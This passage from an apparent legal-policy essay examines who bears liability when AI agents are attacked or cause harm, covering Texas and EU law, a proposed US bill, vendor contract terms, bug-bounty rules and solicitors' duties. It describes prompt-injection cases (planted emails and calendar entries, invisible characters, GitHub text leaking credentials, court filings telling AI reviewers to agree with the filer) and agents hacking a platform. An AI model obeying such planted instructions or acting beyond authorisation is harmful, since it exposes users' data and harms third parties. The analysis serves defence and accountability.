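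Europe's data-protection law partly fills that gap. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation holding the data must prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't escape liability merely because criminals carried out the attack. The standard is still reasonable care, but the burden of proof is reversed, which helps a victim who can't inspect the system.

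### Texas and red-teaming

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects some companies that find their own violations. The Act forbids, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

Under section 552.105 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, the attorney general can't win a case against a company that discovered the violation through testing, including adversarial testing and red-teaming. The same protection applies if the company discovered it through feedback from others, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework such as NIST's. The rule removes one reason to avoid looking for faults. It would be better if the protection clearly depended on fixing them, since a company that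 leaves a known dangerous fault in place hardly deserves it. The Act separately gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

The same section protects a company when another person uses its system in a way the Act prohibits. For claims under the Act, this is nearly the standard that holds only the attacker responsible. But it doesn't cover ordinary negligence suits, so an injured Texan can still argue that a company's red team found the weakness in March and that the company had done nothing about it by June.

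### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Computer-crime laws are hard to apply to a company when nobody there meant to break in. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, senators looked for a way to close this gap.

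Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop a developer or operator.

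Software can't be reckless in the legal sense, so courts would presumably have to look at the operator's conduct. Hawley described it that way before the announcement, saying that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That standard is less strict for operators than reasonable care. A small business whose agent obeyed instructions on a planted web page and attacked a supplier's server would probably escape liability unless the business had ignored an obvious danger.

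The test for developers is reasonable care, although Hawley has promised stricter liability. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that companies should pay for the harm their faulty products cause, which *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) calls strict developer liability. His AI LEAD Act of 2025, which would treat AI systems as products, would also make developers liable for failing to exercise reasonable care, as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, points out.

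Developers of the most capable models would find it hard to deny knowing that their agents can hack. Anthropic said that the model behind Fable 5 can do so. Hawthorne (2026) notes in Law360 that leaders of prominent AI companies have publicly said that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm third parties. Such statements could help prove that a company knew of the danger, but they could also help its defence, because a safeguard can be reasonable without being perfect.

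The criminal penalties are the most doubtful part. Murphy wants heads of AI companies to "face prison time", but experts on the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. They also thought liability would be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong. As reported, the developer test doesn't depend on whether a criminal asked the agent to act, so a developer with poor safeguards might be liable in both cases. Prison seems excessive for an engineer who misjudged what a reasonable safeguard was, but more defensible for an executive who knew there was none.

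The bill has made little visible progress. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position sets him against much of his own party and the White House.

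The November elections may help the bill's supporters. They gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with a 56–44 lead in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But if the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could still veto it.

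## How the duty is divided between model maker, deployer and user

A victim will usually sue the company she dealt with, and that company will then look for others to share the cost. A fair division depends on what each party could have done to prevent the attack.

The model maker can retrain the model. Because its model runs in many products, the maker can also notice the same attack appearing in several of them. The deployer decides what data the system reads, which tools it may call and what it may do without approval. The user decides what to feed in and, in products that request approval, which actions to allow.

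| Party | What it controls | Attack it can best prevent | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training, its own filters, monitoring across customers | A jailbreak that works in many products | Often doesn't know what a deployer has connected |
| Deployer | Data, tools, permissions | Theft or sabotage through a planted email | Usually can't retrain a rented model |
| User | What to feed in, what to approve | A payment to a stranger that a confirmation box shows clearly | Can't see hidden text |

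A user who writes a jailbreak could also prevent it by not writing it, but this is little help to the person he harms.

A business can be a deployer in name but have little control over the system. Companies that gave their staff Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025 had no setting that would have stopped EchoLeak, so Microsoft held most of the controls listed for deployers in the table.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

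The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same model, and a weakness in it costs each one's customers an expected $2,000 a year. The model maker could repair it for $500,000 a year, or each deployer could block the attack for $1,500. The deployers' total would be

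1,000 × $1,500 = $1,500,000

so the model maker should do it. But if only 100 deployers have connected the tool that makes the attack harmful, they can block it for $150,000 in total. The model maker's repair is cheaper only when more than about 333 deployers need it. Weaknesses that most products share therefore belong with the model maker, and dangers that come from an unusual connection belong with the deployer that made it.

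The argument is less convincing when each party can remove only part of the risk. The model maker's training might make a model follow planted instructions less often, while the deployer's limit on outgoing messages makes the attacks that still succeed less harmful. If both precautions are worth their cost, both companies should take them, but a rule that makes one company bear the whole loss gives the other no reason to act. Ordinary negligence law handles this better because a court can ask whether each company failed to take a worthwhile precaution.

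Judging how easily someone can avoid a danger also has to take lost usefulness into account. A user could avoid planted emails by never letting an assistant read his mail, but then he would have no use for the assistant. Avoiding a danger easily also requires knowing about it, which is a serious problem for deployers that rent a model and receive few details about its weaknesses.

### What the contracts shift

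Most deployers accept standard terms that the model maker wrote, although companies could in principle negotiate to place the risk with whoever can handle it best. The law gives model makers a reason to write these terms carefully. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question.

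Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer owns the outputs, and Anthropic promises not to train models on the customer's content. Anthropic also promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of the service infringes intellectual property. This could help a deployer sued over song lyrics, but the promise excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's own inputs or from combining the model with other companies' technology.

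Anthropic makes no similar promise about stolen files. It supplies the service "as is" and doesn't warrant that outputs are accurate. The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and when a person should review them, and it is responsible for all activity under its account. Except for the duties to defend each other, neither side is liable for lost profits or data, and each side's liability is capped at the previous 12 months' fees. If an accounting firm pays $40,000 a year for the model and an attack costs its client $5 million, the firm could recover at most $40,000 from Anthropic, or 0.8% of the loss, and only if it had a valid claim.

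The customer must in turn defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's inputs, or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. This duty covers the conduct of the customer's users, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to it. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) therefore warns businesses with customer-facing chatbots that their users could put them in breach of the policy. If a user jailbreaks such a chatbot and a third party sues Anthropic over the result, the deployer may have to pay for Anthropic's defence, even though Anthropic's training failed.

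A planted email could have the same effect. Anthropic defines inputs as whatever the customer or its users submit. If an assistant fetches a stranger's email and passes it to the model, Anthropic could argue that the customer submitted it. There is an exception to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law. Negligence isn't named, so the parties could dispute whether it counts as a violation of law.

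Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses caused by suspending access, for instance when the law prohibits the service. Under such terms, a company whose product stopped working when Fable 5 went offline could have claimed little.

A deployer that dislikes these terms won't easily find better ones. According to Reworked, every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims accuracy and excludes consequential losses, and they typically cap damages at 12 months' fees. OpenAI's terms for its new Business Hub go further in one respect. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that the terms, as revised on 18 November 2026, include a release of claims arising from a business's own "Business Agent", a chatbot for that business.

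On 9 November, Dickinson Wright warned that a leading AI company's updated terms made business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The wording matches Meta's proposed Commercial Terms. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause: customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" associated with AI features and the resulting content. But the clause never took effect. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* reports that Meta had already paused the new terms by 5 November, and that its US and UK previews of them no longer opened by 10 November.

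The pause doesn't mean that Meta has changed its mind about AI errors, because the protest recounted in Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) was about Meta's plan to crawl businesses' websites. Meta's existing terms for AI-made adverts also make advertisers "solely responsible", but only for deciding whether an output is correct and fit to publish. This is easier to defend, because advertisers can look at an advert before posting it. The paused version would have covered changes made by features that Meta switches on automatically, though Meta says advertisers can opt out of individual features.

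The same words appear in the licence for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, which ConductAtlas reproduces. They make more sense there because a deployer that runs its own copy controls the filters and updates, and Meta can't monitor that copy for attacks or fix it remotely.

Meta's separate Business AI Terms require a business to cover Meta's losses and legal fees from claims over the business's use of Meta's AI agents. Meta did not include these terms among the documents it listed as paused. National Law Review gives the example of an agent that misstates a refund policy on WhatsApp. The business might have to compensate the customer, as Air Canada did, and also pay for Meta's defence.

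Some companies also pass responsibility to whoever approves an action. In *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, reads the software company Splunk's terms as requiring customers to review what its AI agents do, and to compensate Splunk for claims that arise when they fail to. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for their inputs and for the actions Claude takes. *Delegating to Machines The Legal Fine Print*, a set of slides on agents and contracts, calls human confirmation "legal evidence". Tired users may approve requests without reading them, so a confirmation box could give a company a legal defence while protecting almost nobody. A court should ask whether the box showed the user what was about to happen.

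These clauses don't bind a stranger whose tax return leaks, because she never agreed to them. They mostly determine which company bears the loss if she wins a claim. Customers who did agree still keep some rights. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 US states, lets customers reverse certain mistaken transactions made through automated agents, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that no contract can remove this right. It is less clear whether an instruction planted by an attacker counts as a mistake. A company also can't always add a clause by editing a web page. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a US appeals court refused to enforce new terms against a customer who hadn't been told of them.

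### What companies pay outsiders to find

Companies' reward programmes for security researchers show what the companies regard as a flaw in their own products more precisely than their contracts do, since the contracts disclaim a great deal. The four largest programmes differ in detail, but they mostly require an attack to hurt somebody other than the attacker.

| Company | Jailbreaks | Injection by a third party |
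|---|---|---|
| Google (AI programme opened October 2025) | Excluded | Paid if it changes a victim's account or data, or leaks private data |
| Microsoft (Copilot programme) | Excluded if only the attacker is affected | Paid if it has a security impact on another user |
| OpenAI (safety programme opened March 2026) | Excluded, apart from special campaigns | Paid if it hijacks a victim's agent to do harm or leak data, at least half the time |
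| Anthropic | Paid in special programmes for universal jailbreaks | Paid in at least one case involving a coding tool |

Google treats jailbreaks as content problems and wants people to report them through the product instead of its reward programme. This is reasonable, since a company could pay for a thousand wordings of the same jailbreak without making its model noticeably safer. But jailbreaks can still be harmful. OpenAI and Anthropic have each offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons, which would harm people outside the conversation.

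OpenAI's condition that an injection must work at least half the time makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 5% of the time wouldn't qualify, yet an attacker who sends it to 20 people has a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

Rewards for reporting security flaws can be small. In 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues showed that text planted on the code-sharing site GitHub could make three companies' coding agents reveal secret credentials. Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft-owned GitHub paid $500 and Google paid $1,337. These sums are little evidence of how much the companies valued the repair, but they give outsiders a weak incentive to look for flaws.

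Companies sometimes decide that a reported injection isn't their responsibility. In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported that a stranger's calendar entry could lead Claude's desktop app to run code on the user's computer. The user had to have installed extensions connecting the app to both the calendar and the computer, and then make a vague request to deal with upcoming events. LayerX, which sells security products, gave the flaw the maximum severity score. Anthropic declined to fix it, saying it fell outside the company's threat model because users choose which extensions to install and which permissions to grant.

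Anthropic had a point, since the user did connect both extensions. But either extension might be safe on its own, and few people who add a calendar would expect a meeting invitation to reach a tool that runs code. The maker of the app was much better placed than the user to see the danger of combining them and to require approval when data from one extension triggers the other.

Google's refusal to act in an earlier case is harder to defend. In September 2025 the security company FireTail reported that attackers could use invisible characters to pass instructions to Gemini. Google took no action because it considered this social engineering, meaning an attack that relies on deceiving a person. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot resisted the same trick. If competitors can remove the characters before the model reads them, the model maker can prevent the attack most easily, and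 the user, who can't see the characters, is the worst placed to do so.

### What a deployer needs to know

A deployer that must choose safe permissions needs test results for products like its own, including the number of attempts and the test conditions. It also needs to know which weaknesses remain. Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells agent controls to banks, told Constantin (2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*) that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". A bank can plan for missed injections much better if the supplier also says which tools and kinds of document caused most of the failures.

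Customers learned of EchoLeak only after Microsoft had repaired it. When deployers can protect themselves by restricting a feature, the supplier can name that feature before repairing the flaw, without revealing how the attack works.

Deployers also need notice when the model or its filters change. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most changes to its commercial terms, but that clause doesn't cover changes to a model. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July blocked more ordinary coding requests, which could have disrupted a deployer's product even if the deployer had changed nothing. A new model can also be worse in some respects, as Opus 5.5 was at refusing malicious requests. A deployer should be able to keep the old version long enough to repeat its tests on the new one. Urgent repairs can't wait for these tests, but the model maker can explain the repairs afterwards.

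Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give companies that build systems on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the inputs it accepts, what is needed to integrate it, and information about its training data. Makers of free, open models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

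That annex doesn't list attack success rates. Annex XI requires makers of systemic-risk models to document their evaluation results and adversarial testing, but that documentation is for regulators, who can request it. A company building an email assistant could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing how often the model obeys planted instructions. This is a good argument, but the supplier may already have handed over everything it is required to give the company.

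Article 53 also helps only those who build systems. A business that buys a finished chatbot depends on what its provider passes on. For high-risk systems, Article 13 will require the provider to tell deployers what level of cybersecurity it tested the system for and which known circumstances could lower that level, but this duty is subject to the same postponement as Article 15. Until it applies, a business buying a hiring tool should ask for this information in the contract if it wants it.

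Deployers also need to keep the model maker informed, because a deployer may be the first to see an attack succeed, but only the model maker can repair the model for everyone. Anthropic's terms require customers to report promptly if they believe their account has been compromised. A deployer that notices a new prompt injection has good reason to report it too, even if no contract requires it.

### Solicitors and their opponents' documents

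Some users have professional duties to other people. A solicitor who puts an opponent's documents into an AI tool is using text from someone with a direct interest in misleading her. If the tool leaves out a damaging admission, her client may lose the case. In a sense she is also a deployer, since her firm chose the tool and uses it in a service the firm sells.

Two recent cases show that the danger is real, although both attempts were crude. In Brazil, lawyers put a command in a petition telling any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents. The court's system detected and blocked the command. In the Connecticut case *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a claimant without a lawyer hid white text in his filings telling AI reviewers to agree with him and treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. The court said it didn't use AI to review filings, but it revoked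 his right to file electronically.

Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, argues that the most likely victim of such text is the opposing solicitor rather than the judge. The Brazilian command fits this argument, because an opponent normally contests a petition. Smith, who works at the law firm Lewis Silkin, also points out that a solicitor's own client could give her a document containing hidden instructions, which she could then pass on without knowing.

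He advises solicitors to ask suppliers how their tools process outside documents, to consider where each document came from, and never to rely on an AI summary of someone else's material without checking the originals. Suppliers told him that their tools treat uploads as untrusted data, but admitted that no system can certify a document as free of injected instructions. Unexplained white space, tiny print or a sentence addressed to an "assistant" should make a reader suspicious, though a skilled attacker will leave no such signs.

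Checking every document would remove most of the reason for using the tool, but Smith's view of where the risk lies suggests a compromise. Most documents in a lawsuit date from before anyone expected a dispute, so their authors had no reason to write instructions for an opponent's software. Suppose a case has 5,000 documents, of which 200 date from after the dispute began. At three minutes each, a solicitor would need 250 hours to read them all but only 10 to read the later ones. She could read the 200 herself, along with any older document her argument depends on, and use the tool to sort the rest.

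The English High Court dealt with a similar failure in *Ayinde* (2025), where lawyers had cited cases that didn't exist. It held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. Expecting the same care with an AI summary of an opponent's witness statement would be a small step. A solicitor who made sensible checks and still missed a well-hidden instruction would have a reasonable defence, but not if she had sent her client the summary without opening the statement, whatever the supplier had promised about its filters.
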